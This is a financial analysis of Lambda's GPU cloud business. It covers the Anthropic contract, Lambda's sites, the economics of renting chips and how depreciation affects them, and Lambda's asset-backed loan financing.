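Cancellation rights can make a backlog less secure even when everything opens on time. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the rocket company that also rents out AI computing power, is worth up to $45 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. There is no evidence of such a clause in Lambda's contract. If there were one, Anthropic would be firmly bound to pay only about $1.4 billion at any moment, or three months' rent, instead of $35 billion. A short notice period is less likely here because lenders seldom finance chips against a contract that can end so easily, but Lambda's prospectus will be the first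 real chance to check.

### The sites Lambda has today

The table shows the sites that Sacra names, with the Texas site for comparison.

| Site | How Lambda holds it | Power | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | Not stated | 24 MW at first, possibly over 100 MW later | Opening or filling up during 2026, for one customer |
| Chicago | Through EdgeConneX, a data center developer | 23 MW | Opening or filling up during 2026, for one customer |
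| Atlanta | Through EdgeConneX | At least 7 MW | Opening or filling up during 2026 |
| Vernon, California | Lease from Prime Data Centers | 21 MW | In use |
| Mountain View, California | All of a site run by ECL | 142 kW per system, total not stated | In use, on hydrogen power |
| Nueces County, Texas | Access through Nvidia, by press reports | About 350 MW | First power due in early 2027 |

Sacra says Lambda is moving from rented space toward its own buildings, but it counts the Vernon site, which Lambda leases, as part of this "owned footprint". Sacra does not clearly identify any building that Lambda owns outright. Owning buildings would give Lambda more control over its costs and schedule, while leasing requires less money upfront but leaves Lambda exposed to other companies' delays.

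The first four sites total about 75 megawatts. Lambda has other space, but the Anthropic contract alone requires more than four times the combined capacity of these four sites, all in one place. Lambda has shown that it can run sites of about 20 megawatts, but nothing on the list shows that it can install and connect well over 100,000 chips on a schedule. Its stated goal is larger still, at 3 gigawatts and more than a million GPUs by 2030.

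### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's sales are growing very fast. In May 2026 it disclosed a revenue run rate of $47 billion, compared with $10 billion of revenue in the whole of the previous year, Quartz (2026) reported. A run rate projects revenue from a recent month or so over a full year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to go public, reports $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, according to *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article from The Culled Criterion, a site that uses AI in its writing. Anthropic's business also brought in more cash than it spent in those six months. The $80.7 billion loss it reported for the same period came mostly from revaluing convertible notes, which doesn't use cash.

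At $5.8 billion a year, Lambda's contract would take about 18% of Anthropic's revenue at the first-half pace and 12% at the May run rate. That looks affordable on its own, but the contract is only 5.5% of Anthropic's computing agreements with its many suppliers, which total about $637 billion according to the filing. The table shows some of the largest agreements for which both the value and the length are known. The Amazon figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2026).

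| Supplier | Total | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | About 3 years, to May 2029 | $15 billion |
| Amazon | Over $100 billion | 10 years | Over $10 billion |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | 6 years | $7.4 billion |
| Lambda | $35 billion | 6 years | $5.8 billion |

These four add up to more than $38 billion a year, while revenue at the first-half pace would be under $33 billion. Anthropic does not owe all of this yet, since Nscale's site should open in 2027 and Lambda's may open later. The main concern is 2028 and after, when most of the agreements will overlap. If Anthropic spread the full $637 billion over ten years, it would need about $64 billion a year for computing alone, well above its May run rate. It can pay that only if sales keep growing quickly or investors keep supplying money. Investors have been willing so far, and InterCapital put Anthropic's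 value at $965 billion when Anthropic first filed for an IPO in June.

Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its commitments to cloud providers are fixed, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Lambda's six-year contract therefore depends on revenue from users who can switch to a rival model within days. Anthropic will very likely be able to pay when the Texas site opens, but whether it can still pay in 2032 is much harder to judge.

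东方财富网 says that Lambda's valuation may depend heavily on Anthropic's ability to keep paying, but that reliable GPU capacity is scarce enough for investors to accept that risk. The argument is that Lambda could rent the chips to someone else if Anthropic left. Prices in 2026 support this, since Lambda's hourly rates rose by about a third between January and October. A customer who dropped out then would have been easy to replace, possibly at a higher price.

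That argument is weaker in the situation where Lambda would need it. Anthropic is one of the largest buyers of computing power in the world, and it would probably stop paying only if demand for AI had fallen or a rival had taken its customers. In either case, Nscale's 460 megawatts and the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX and others could come onto the market in the same months as Lambda's 350 megawatts. If demand had fallen, prices would be down everywhere. If a rival had taken Anthropic's customers, it would need more chips but could choose from many sellers.

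If Anthropic stopped paying two years after the site was full, Lambda would have received $11.7 billion and would still be owed $23.3 billion. It would lose nothing if it immediately found new customers at the old price. If it took six months and had to accept half the price because the chips were by then two years old, it would collect $10.2 billion over the rest of the six years. The shortfall of about $13 billion, before anything Lambda recovered from Anthropic in court, would be more than three times the $4 billion it is now trying to raise.

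## Does renting out AI chips make money?

In a typical year, a rented AI chip brings in two or three times what it costs to run. Most of the cost comes at the start, so whether the owner makes a profit depends on how many years the chip earns good rent. Nobody yet knows how many years that will be for the chips on sale in 2026. Lambda was still losing money in its latest public results, which run to September 2025.

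### What one chip costs and earns

Hashrate Index, a data site for bitcoin miners, many of whom now also run AI chips, sums up the business in one equation:

profit = (hourly rent × share of hours sold × hours in the period) − power − maintenance − fixed operating costs − depreciation − interest

Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years the owner expects to use the chip. A $75,000 chip expected to last five years costs $15,000 a year in the accounts, although the owner paid for it on the first day.

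This example uses Nvidia's GB300, which Lambda already runs in California. Nvidia's standard system is a rack of 72 GPUs. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts a rack at about $5 million, based on purchase orders from August 2026, plus several hundred thousand dollars for networking. If the networking costs $400,000, each GPU comes to $75,000.

Contract prices for GB300s are mostly private, but two of Lambda's deals suggest what the chips rent for. A 100-megawatt site holds about 48,000 of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). At that density, Anthropic would pay Lambda just under $4 an hour for each chip in Texas; at the Kansas City density, it would pay $4.60. Nvidia is renting roughly 10,000 chips from Lambda for four years, a deal that Sacra values at $1.3 billion, or $3.71 an hour per chip. The example uses $4.00 and assumes that customers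 pay for 90% of the hours. Customers with long contracts pay for nearly all hours, while Sacra assumes 80% in its example of a rented H100.

For running costs, CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* gives a market average of $170 to $200 a month for each kilowatt of data center space, and allows 4% of the purchase price a year for spare parts and support. CloudRift, which sells computing power itself, is pricing single servers. Large tenants pay less for space. Hut 8's second lease at Beacon Point, for example, averages about $155 per kilowatt a month over 15 years.

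| Item, for one GB300 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rack | $69,400 | Purchase orders, August 2026 |
| Share of the networking | $5,600 | Assumption: $400,000 a rack |
| **Purchase cost** | **$75,000** | |
| Rent per year | $31,500 | Assumption: $4.00 an hour, 90% of hours sold |
| Data center space | $4,400 | 142 kW a rack, $185 per kW a month |
| Electricity | $1,700 | Assumption: billed separately, 8 cents per kWh, 25% extra for cooling |
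| Spare parts and support | $3,000 | 4% of purchase cost |
| Staff, software and insurance | $900 | Assumption |
| **Running cost per year** | **$10,000** | |

The payback time is how long the chip takes to return its purchase price:

payback time = cost per GPU ÷ (yearly rent − yearly running cost)

The payback time here is $75,000 ÷ ($31,500 − $10,000), or about three and a half years. If customers paid for only 80% of the hours, it would be eight months longer. The price of the rack matters more. Spheron (2026), another seller of GPU time, found estimates for a GB300 rack from $3.7 million to $6.5 million, which would put the payback time between 2.6 and 4.6 years.

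Telecom Ramblings' *Why colos are moving up the stack into bare metal and GPUaaS* gives a payback time of 24 to 30 months for typical GPU projects, which is shorter than three and a half years. The GB300 would have to rent for roughly $5 to $6 an hour to pay back that fast. Lambda's October list price for the older B200 was higher than that, so the shorter payback time is believable for chips that Lambda rents out by the hour at full price, but much less believable for chips rented to a customer that takes a whole building.

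### Four, five or six years

The next calculation adds depreciation and interest. It assumes the owner borrows the full $75,000 at 8% and repays it evenly over the chip's life. The average balance is then half the loan, and interest averages $3,000 a year.

| | 4-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $18,750 | $15,000 | $12,500 |
| Profit per year at $4.00 an hour | −$200 | $3,500 | $6,000 |
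| Profit per year at $2.80 an hour (30% less) | −$9,700 | −$5,900 | −$3,400 |
| Rent needed to break even | $4.03 | $3.55 | $3.23 |
| Yearly return before interest, at $4.00 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 18.2% |

At $4.00 an hour, the chip roughly breaks even if it lasts four years and makes a decent profit if it lasts six. If rent falls 30%, it loses money in every case. Running costs stay the same, so the cash left over drops by 44% and payback takes 6.2 years, longer than any of the three lifespans.

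The last row may explain much of a public disagreement. According to ARPU, a technology newsletter, Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies he thinks are overpriced, argued that these deals earn 5% to 8% before tax and interest. SemiAnalysis puts the return on most four- to five-year contracts in the teens. They may be measuring slightly different things, but in this example the same chip at the same rent returns close to Chanos' figure if it lasts four years and close to SemiAnalysis' if it lasts five or six.

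The example is probably a little generous. Its margin after running costs is 68%, while McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* gives 55% to 65% as typical for companies renting out bare metal. ARPU reports that McKinsey's figure falls to between 14% and 16% after depreciation over five to six years, compared with 21% to 29% in the example.

Even so, the Anthropic contract looks much better with these inputs than with Jensen Huang's construction costs. At SemiAnalysis' density, 350 megawatts would hold 168,000 GB300s, costing about $12.6 billion at $75,000 each. Huang's range, which may include the building, implied at least $28 billion. The Texas chips will probably be newer and more expensive than the GB300. Depending on their price, which is not yet public, the contract could be very profitable or only modestly so.

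### Lambda's own results

Lambda has not published audited accounts. Its results are known only through Sacra and press reports, and some of the numbers are Sacra's estimates.

| Period | Revenue | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $425 million | |
| First half of 2025 | Over $250 million, up 33% | Gross margin about 50%, net loss about $24 million |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | Over $520 million | Net loss about $175 million |
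| 2025 | About $700 million (Sacra's estimate) | |
| 2026 | Over $1.5 billion (Lambda's forecast) | |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Lambda's cloud business had a gross margin of about 61%, well within McKinsey's range. That range leaves out depreciation, and Lambda's figure very likely does too, since a neocloud that kept 61% of its revenue after paying for its chips would be unlikely to be losing money. The margin shows that Lambda's costs of running its machines are normal, but it is weak evidence of whether the machines earn back their purchase price.

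The two loss figures are hard to reconcile. If Lambda lost $24 million in the first half of 2025 and $175 million over the twelve months to September, it lost about $150 million in the other six months, on revenue of around $270 million. This may be because of a one-off accounting charge, or because Lambda was already paying for chips and buildings that weren't yet bringing in revenue. The first-half loss alone, about 10 cents per dollar of revenue, gives too favorable a picture.

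Year-over-year sales growth accelerated during 2025, from nearly 60% in the second quarter to 80% in the third. Asplund puts growth for the year at 79%, but that compares annualized revenue in December 2025, $760 million, with revenue for all of 2024. Sacra compares full years and gets about 65%.

Lambda's 2026 forecast requires sales to at least double again. Lambda was taking in about $63 million a month in December, and $1.5 billion a year averages $125 million a month. If sales rose by the same amount every month, they would have to reach an annual pace of about $2.1 billion by the end of 2026. Lambda could manage that if the Kansas City and Chicago sites opened on time, since none of that growth depends on Texas. The revenue forecast came without a profit forecast.

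Fast growth can temporarily increase a neocloud's losses, because depreciation and interest begin before a new site is full. CoreWeave, whose accounts are public, lost $1.17 billion in 2025 after paying $1.23 billion in net interest, according to veda.ng. Lambda's loans have grown since September 2025, so its interest bill almost certainly has too.

### How fast chips lose value

Companies choose their own depreciation period, within limits that their auditors accept. CoreWeave, Google and Microsoft have generally used six years for their servers, Meta five and a half, and Nebius, another listed neocloud, four. The choice doesn't affect the cash a company receives, but it can determine whether the company reports a profit. CoreWeave's depreciation for the third quarter of 2025 was about $630 million. Using four years instead of six would have raised it to about $945 million and turned CoreWeave's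 small operating profit into a loss. In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, based much of his case against AI companies on these depreciation periods. Lambda's period is not public.

Those who argue that the chips have a short useful life point out that Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months, by Sacra's count, and that each one does more work for the same electricity. When power is scarce, an old chip takes up space that a new one could use more profitably. Those who argue for a longer life reply that customers keep renting the old chips. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is still on the rental market.

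Rents for the H100, released in 2022, are the best test so far because they have a fairly long record. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The range covers the middle half of prices on one-year contracts, and the composite index combines posted prices with contract surveys.

| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Midpoint | Composite index |
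|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70 to $3.40 | $3.05 | None |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50 to $3.10 | $2.80 | $5.78 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80 to $2.10 | $1.95 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50 to $2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00 to $2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 | $2.40 | None |

The contract price fell by 44% over two and a half years, then regained more than half of that loss within six months. SemiAnalysis had heard of H100 contracts renewed in early 2026 at the same rate customers had first signed two or three years earlier. Few people expected this, because the newer Blackwell chips were supposed to make the H100 uncompetitive. Demand from AI agents and open models grew faster than the supply of new chips, and higher memory prices made some operators delay buying servers. SemiAnalysis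 helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it knows the market well but also does business with companies that gain when prices rise.

The composite index barely moved while contract prices jumped. It gives extra weight to the large clouds, and providers often leave their posted hourly prices unchanged for months. In mid-October 2026, one index put H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Lambda was asking $3.99 or more.

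Owners' returns depended heavily on when they bought their chips. Suppose one company bought H100s at the start of 2023 and another at the start of 2025, and each signed a new one-year rental contract every January. Each paid $30,000 per GPU (CloudRift's price for a server, divided by eight), spent $6,000 a year running it, and sold 90% of its hours. The first company would recover its purchase price in about 21 months, while the second would recover only 58% in two years. Buyers in 2023 probably paid more than $30,000 per GPU, but the gap would still be wide.

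Rental prices for newer chips have swung more sharply. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that the B200's price on one index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Over a longer period, price changes clearly vary with a chip's age. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compared median posted prices in October 2024 and November 2026. They rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the A100 and H100, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. The mix of chips and sellers changed over the two years, so only the broad direction is reliable.

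The H100's price history can support either side, depending on the end date chosen. The one-year price fell by about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, but by only about 8% a year if the period is extended to April 2026. In the GB300 example, if the rent starts at $4.00 and follows the market down, an 8% yearly fall would leave the owner a profit of only about $2,000 per chip over six years. With a 21% fall, the chip would be worth switching off after five years, having returned $54,000 of its $75,000 cost before interest. A six-year life is realistic in the sense that someone will still want the chip in its sixth year, but that alone does not make it a good investment, because the rent that year may barely cover the electricity and floor space.

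### The market in late 2026

Most of the evidence that AI chips have long lives comes from a period of shortage, and by late November 2026 the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per hour, and Anthropic was handing chips back, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That 29% cut is almost the same size as the fall that produces a loss in every column of the GB300 example, although SpaceX started from a far higher price. Brokers also said that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

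GPU rents have fallen for only a few weeks, and the fall may not last. Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents still rose over 2026 as a whole. But he also found that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI developers charge for, had plunged because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. People were using more AI, but growth in spending on it had slowed sharply. Lambda's customers were therefore paying more for chips while charging less for tokens. They can keep doing so only if each chip serves many more tokens or investors cover the difference.

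### What a fixed price protects

A long fixed-price contract protects Lambda from such swings while it lasts. If Anthropic pays $4.00 an hour for all six years, a chip like the GB300 in the example earns about $36,000 after its purchase price and interest.

With a four-year contract, such as the one Nvidia signed, the price risk and all of the profit fall in the fifth and sixth years. Four years at $4.00 would bring in $86,000 after running costs, while the chip and four years of interest cost $87,000. The owner would end the contract with no profit, no debt and a four-year-old chip. If market rents had been falling by 8% a year, the chip would then rent for $2.87 and earn about $23,000 over the next two years. If they had been falling by 21% a year, it would rent for $1.56 and earn about $2,000.

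Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds* compares GPU clouds with landlords, which lease out only a building with power. Landlords take in $1.2 million to $2.3 million a year per megawatt, and their tenants bear the risk that the chips go out of date. GPU clouds often take in $7 million to $13 million but keep more of that risk. In Texas, Hut 8 would receive about $1.9 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity on its second lease, and Lambda would receive about $16.7 million. If Nvidia turns out to own the Texas chips, it would carry some of Lambda's risk.

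Falling rents also give the customer a reason to end the contract early. If rents dropped by 30%, Anthropic would be paying Lambda about $1.75 billion a year more than the same chips would cost elsewhere. It could ask for a lower price in return for a longer term, or use any right it has to cancel. Lambda could insist on the existing contract, but that would mean a dispute with its largest customer.

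Fixed prices also limit what Lambda earns when rents rise. SemiAnalysis names providers with short contracts and many H100s among the main winners from the 2026 price rise, because they could charge the new rates soonest. By moving to multi-year contracts, Lambda gave up part of that gain on the chips it had already committed, but the move will have been right if rents keep falling in 2027.

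## How does Lambda pay for the chips, and why does it need equity as well as loans?

Lambda uses loans to cover much of the gap between buying chips and collecting rent on them. Between May and October 2026 it arranged at least $2.7 billion of new borrowing, more than the $2.36 billion of equity that Sacra counts over its whole history. But lenders usually want the borrower to pay part of the cost, and some release their money only when the chips are running. Lambda has to get the rest from shareholders or its own income.

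### Paying before the rent arrives

Fast growth uses up cash even when every batch of servers turns out to be profitable. If Lambda bought $500 million of servers every quarter, and each batch took six months from payment to customer acceptance, it would always have $1 billion in servers that weren't yet earning revenue. Doubling its purchases would raise that to $2 billion.

Once it is running, a GB300 still takes about three and a half years to earn back its price. A company that bought chips only with rental income could not equip a site like the one planned for Anthropic in Texas. Customers sometimes pay part of the rent in advance, which helps, but Lambda has not disclosed whether its customers do.

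### Borrowing through a separate company

Lambda's recent loans resemble project finance, which banks have used for decades to fund power plants. A bank lends for the plant because a utility has signed a contract to buy the electricity, as Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) explains. Lambda's lenders similarly rely on the customer's promise to pay rent, with the servers as backup if the customer doesn't pay.

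The borrower is usually a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds only the servers and the customer's contract. It buys the servers with the loan and collects the customer's rent. It normally pays its running costs first, then the lenders' interest and repayments, and Lambda gets whatever remains.

Lambda has published few details of these arrangements, but its rival CoreWeave has to publish more because it is a listed company. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) describes an $8.5 billion loan to one of its subsidiaries. The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns and on CoreWeave's shares in it. If the subsidiary defaults, they can sell the servers or take over the subsidiary and keep renting them out. The loan is non-recourse, which means the lenders cannot pursue CoreWeave itself for a shortfall, except under some limited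 guarantees.

Other terms make a default less likely. The amount CoreWeave can borrow depends on the equipment's purchase price and the income CoreWeave expects from it. The loan restricts the dividends the subsidiary can pay to its parent, and the subsidiary has to keep enough cash for about three months of interest, repayments and running costs. If a customer stopped paying, the subsidiary would have roughly three months to collect the rent or find another customer before it ran out of money.

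Lambda's announcements do not mention a guarantee from the parent company, so its loans may also be non-recourse. Non-recourse loans would protect Lambda's other assets if one contract failed, but Lambda would still lose whatever it had invested in that financing vehicle and would find it harder to get the next loan.

Lambda's shareholders are therefore paid after two groups of lenders. Each vehicle's lenders have the first claim on the rent it receives, and banks that lend to Lambda itself can claim its other assets and any cash the vehicles pass on to it.

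### The loans since 2024

The table gives the known terms of Lambda's main loans. Lambda announced all of them except the short-dated debt for Microsoft's chips, which Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people. SOFR is a benchmark interest rate based on overnight lending between financial institutions, and it moves with the market.

| Loan | Size | Interest | Rating | Final repayment | Security |
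|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie vehicle, 2024 | $500 million | – | – | – | GPUs and the income from them |
| JPMorgan facility, August 2025, increased May 2026 | $275 million, then $1 billion | – | – | – | First claim on Lambda assets |
| Term loan B, August 2026 | $926 million | SOFR + 3.00% | Baa2 | December 31, 2030 | Servers and contracted rent |
| Private debt for Microsoft's chips, August 2026 | About $1 billion | – | – | Short-dated | – |
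| Delayed-draw loan, October 2026 | $1.008 billion | 6.78%, fixed | Baa1 and A (low) | – | Servers and contracted rent |

The 2024 loan came from Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and used a special purpose vehicle (SPV). But when Lambda (2026) announced the price of its term loan B, it called that loan its "first large-scale private cloud GPU asset-backed SPV financing". Both can be true if the Macquarie money paid for chips in Lambda's public cloud, where many customers rent by the hour. The term loan B pays for chips that one customer has committed to use.

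The JPMorgan facility is more like an ordinary company's bank borrowing. Lambda (2025) said it had designed the facility to grow with the business, and nine months later the lenders raised it to $1 billion. According to *Lambda $1 billion senior secured credit facility*, by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Lambda, the increase consisted of a $100 million term loan, a $300 million loan that Lambda can take in stages, and $327.5 million more on a revolver, which lets Lambda borrow up to a limit, repay and borrow again. Lambda can use the facility for chips, working capital and general purposes, which makes it the most flexible of these loans. The $1 billion is a limit, and Lambda hasn't said how much it has borrowed.

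A term loan B is a loan that banks arrange and then sell to many institutional investors, such as funds that buy and trade loans. Its borrowers usually have ratings below investment grade. Lambda first offered $917 million of debt at up to 3.75 percentage points over SOFR, priced at 99 cents on the dollar, according to The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (2026). Investors had already placed orders for nearly $2 billion. Lambda was able to borrow slightly more, at 3.00 points over SOFR and 99.5 cents on the dollar. The lower margin alone saves it about $7 million in a full year at the starting balance.

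Moody's rated the loan Baa2, its second-lowest investment grade. The rating applies only to this loan, whose payments come from a customer with a strong credit record, and Lambda as a whole could well be a riskier borrower. The customer is Nvidia, according to press reports, and the loan pays for GB300 chips.

Two weeks after pricing that loan, Lambda sought more debt. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that JPMorgan had arranged about $1 billion of private, short-dated debt for chips that Microsoft would lease. Lambda expected to get the chips running quickly and repay the debt soon afterwards, according to *Lambda获10亿债务融资购英伟达AI芯片租给微软* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

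On October 1, Lambda closed a delayed-draw term loan, which it can draw in stages as each cluster goes into service. The lenders' money therefore funds only working machines that have a paying customer. Global Data Center Hub reports that the loan covers three deployments for two investment-grade customers, and that Lambda marketed it to insurers and other fixed-income investors. Moody's rated it one step above the August loan, and Morningstar DBRS, a smaller agency, rated it slightly higher still.

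Borrowers typically have 12 to 24 months to draw such a loan, according to White & Case's *Delayed-draw facilities*, and they usually pay a fee on the part they have not yet drawn. CoreWeave pays 0.50% a year on the undrawn part of its $8.5 billion loan. At that rate, Lambda would pay about $5 million a year on its October loan if it drew nothing.

### Are the last two loans the same money?

The October loan is almost exactly the size of the short-dated debt and came five weeks later, so Lambda may have taken it out to replace that debt. No public report confirms this.

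If Microsoft's chips pay back as slowly as GB300s, rent alone would take years to repay the short-dated debt, so Lambda probably expected to replace it with money from another source, such as a longer loan, a large advance from Microsoft or new equity. A delayed-draw loan would suit this well, because it pays out when the chips start working.

However, the October loan covers two customers, while reports on the short-dated August debt name only Microsoft, so part of the October money is presumably for another customer. Most likely, the October loan will repay some or most of the August debt as Microsoft's clusters open, in which case adding the two together would count many of the same chips twice.

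With the JPMorgan facility and the term loan B, Lambda's borrowing arrangements total about $2.9 billion if the October loan fully replaces the short-dated debt, or $3.9 billion if it replaces none. These totals exclude whatever Lambda still owes on the Macquarie loan and the convertible notes reported in early 2026. Actual debt is probably lower, since Lambda may not have drawn the full amounts.

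### Repaying the $926 million

The term loan B is fully amortizing, which means Lambda repays all of it in installments, with no lump sum due at the end. Lambda (2026) said when the loan closed on August 27 that the repayment schedule follows the contracted payments and the useful life of the servers. The exact schedule is not public, but an example with equal monthly payments gives a good idea of it.

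The starting interest rate depends on SOFR. The Next Web put a loan to Nebius at SOFR plus 2.50 points, or roughly 6.8%, which implies a SOFR of about 4.3% and a rate of 7.3% for Lambda. Over 52 months, the payment is:

monthly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−52), where r is the monthly rate, 7.3% ÷ 12

That comes to $20.8 million a month, or $250 million a year. The last column of the table assumes that the loan covered 80% of the cost of the chips, or $60,000 each, which would mean about 15,400 chips.

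| Period | Interest | Repaid | Still owed at the end | Still owed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2026 | $22 million | $61 million | $865 million | $56,000 |
| 2027 | $57 million | $193 million | $672 million | $43,500 |
| 2028 | $42 million | $208 million | $464 million | $30,000 |
| 2029 | $26 million | $223 million | $240 million | $15,600 |
| 2030 | $10 million | $240 million | $0 | $0 |

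Lambda would pay about $157 million in total interest. Because of the issue price, it would receive only $921 million at the start, which adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to the cost of the loan.

If the customer stopped paying at the end of 2028, the lenders would still be owed $30,000 per chip, or 40% of its cost. If a new customer took over at once at a 30% lower rent, the chips would bring in $186 million a year after running costs, too little for the scheduled payments but enough to repay the lenders about nine months late. At half the original rent, repayment would take until 2035, when the chips would be nearly nine years old, and the lenders would probably lose money. Lambda would get nothing from the chips until the lenders were repaid.

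If the default came earlier, at the end of 2027, with the same 30% cut in rent, the lenders would have to wait about 14 extra months. This is why they prefer fast repayment. 9fin, a news service for debt investors, says the future value of the chips is the biggest concern for potential lenders to CoreWeave, and that full amortization is the answer. The Next Web objects that a four-year schedule avoids the question. Both have a point, because the schedule greatly reduces how much the lenders need old chips to be worth, but only if the customer keeps paying for the first few years.

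### What shareholders' money pays for

The next table shows why lenders normally would not fund the full price of the chips, though in principle they could. It uses the same loan terms and the same GB300, which brings in $21,500 a year after running costs.

| Share of the cost that lenders fund | Loan payments per chip per year | Left for Lambda | Fall in rent that leaves Lambda nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
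| 100% | $20,200 | $1,300 | 4% |
| 90% | $18,200 | $3,300 | 10% |
| 80% | $16,200 | $5,300 | 17% |
| 70% | $14,200 | $7,300 | 23% |

With a loan for the full price of the chips, the vehicle would miss a payment if it lost two or three weeks' rent in a year. With a loan for 80% of the price, it could lose about two months' rent before missing one. The same margin makes the arrangement attractive to shareholders when all goes well, because Lambda puts in $15,000 per chip, gets back about $23,000 over the life of the loan, and then owns the chip free of debt. But if the rent falls by 17%, Lambda gets nothing until the lenders are repaid.

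Equity also has to cover costs that chip loans do not, such as the buildings for the data centers Lambda has started to develop itself. Landlords also want security. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $314 million of letters of credit outstanding, mostly to guarantee its leases. These are promises by a bank to pay if the tenant does not, and they reduce how much CoreWeave can borrow elsewhere. A company that is still making losses also needs cash to cover them.

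Lambda also needs cash up front with delayed-draw loans, because it has to pay for each cluster before it can draw the money. If it bought $500 million of equipment a quarter and waited six months for each loan, an 80% loan would eventually return $400 million of each batch. Lambda would still have to fund the other $100 million permanently, plus $1 billion to carry the two batches being installed. The short-dated debt for Microsoft's chips probably covered the installation period, but such borrowing depends on investors being willing to lend at short notice.

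If all of the reported $4 billion went into equipment, the amount it could support would depend on what share the lenders funded:

equipment = equity ÷ (1 − share that lenders fund)

If loans cover 80% of the cost, $4 billion of equity supports $20 billion of equipment, with the other $16 billion borrowed. The table shows how many megawatts $20 billion would buy at $36 million per megawatt, based on GB300s at $75,000 each, and at $90 million per megawatt, the middle of Jensen Huang's range.

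| Share that lenders fund | Loans | Equipment | Capacity at $36 million per MW | Capacity at $90 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 278 MW | 111 MW |
| 70% | $9.3 billion | $13.3 billion | 370 MW | 148 MW |
| 80% | $16.0 billion | $20.0 billion | 556 MW | 222 MW |
| 90% | $36.0 billion | $40.0 billion | 1,111 MW | 444 MW |

If loans cover 90% of the equipment's cost instead of 80%, the same equity supports twice as much equipment. If they cover only 60%, it supports half as much as at 80%. A higher percentage also leaves less room for error, because at 90%, a 10% loss on the equipment would wipe out everything the shareholders had put in. Only the parties to the deals know the percentage for Lambda's loans.

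The $4 billion round looks about the right size for the Anthropic contract of about 350 megawatts. At GB300 prices, the chips would cost $12.6 billion, and Lambda would need $2.5 billion of equity if loans covered 80% of that. At Huang's prices, the chips would cost $31.5 billion, and Lambda would need $6.3 billion of equity with the same share of loans. For $4 billion to be enough, loans would have to cover at least 87%. Lambda may need far less equity if Nvidia owns the Texas chips.

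Lambda's 2030 goal of 3 gigawatts "under management" would cost about $108 billion at GB300 prices. A 20% share would be $21.6 billion, more than five times the reported round. The goal might include chips that other companies own, and Lambda can put cash left over from older contracts into new ones. Even so, the target almost certainly requires several more rounds of equity.

Lambda could avoid debt by selling more shares, but existing owners would lose a large part of the company. If it raised the full $12.6 billion for Texas as equity at a pre-money valuation of $14.5 billion, the new investors would own 46%.

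### How safe is the debt?

Supporters of these loans argue that the customer's contract removes most of the risk. The customer has promised to pay for about as long as the loan lasts, the borrower repays in installments, and the lenders can take the servers if it defaults. Falling borrowing costs suggest that more lenders now accept this argument. CoreWeave's accounts show an effective interest rate of 15% on its oldest delayed-draw loan and 7% on its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026.

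Three loans CoreWeave took within five months show how much depends on the customer and the contract's length. The interest rate for the March loan applies to its floating-rate part.

| CoreWeave loan | Size | Customers | Length of contracts | Moody's rating | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | One, investment grade | As long as the loan | A3 | SOFR + 2.25% |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two, below investment grade | As long as the loan | Ba2 | SOFR + 4.50% |
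| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | A varied group | About 3 years, for a 5-year loan | Ba2 | SOFR + 5.50% |

Friedman points out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the March and May loans had the same lead banks and nearly the same design. The main difference was who had promised to pay, and it doubled the margin over SOFR, so the chips themselves evidently gave lenders only limited reassurance.

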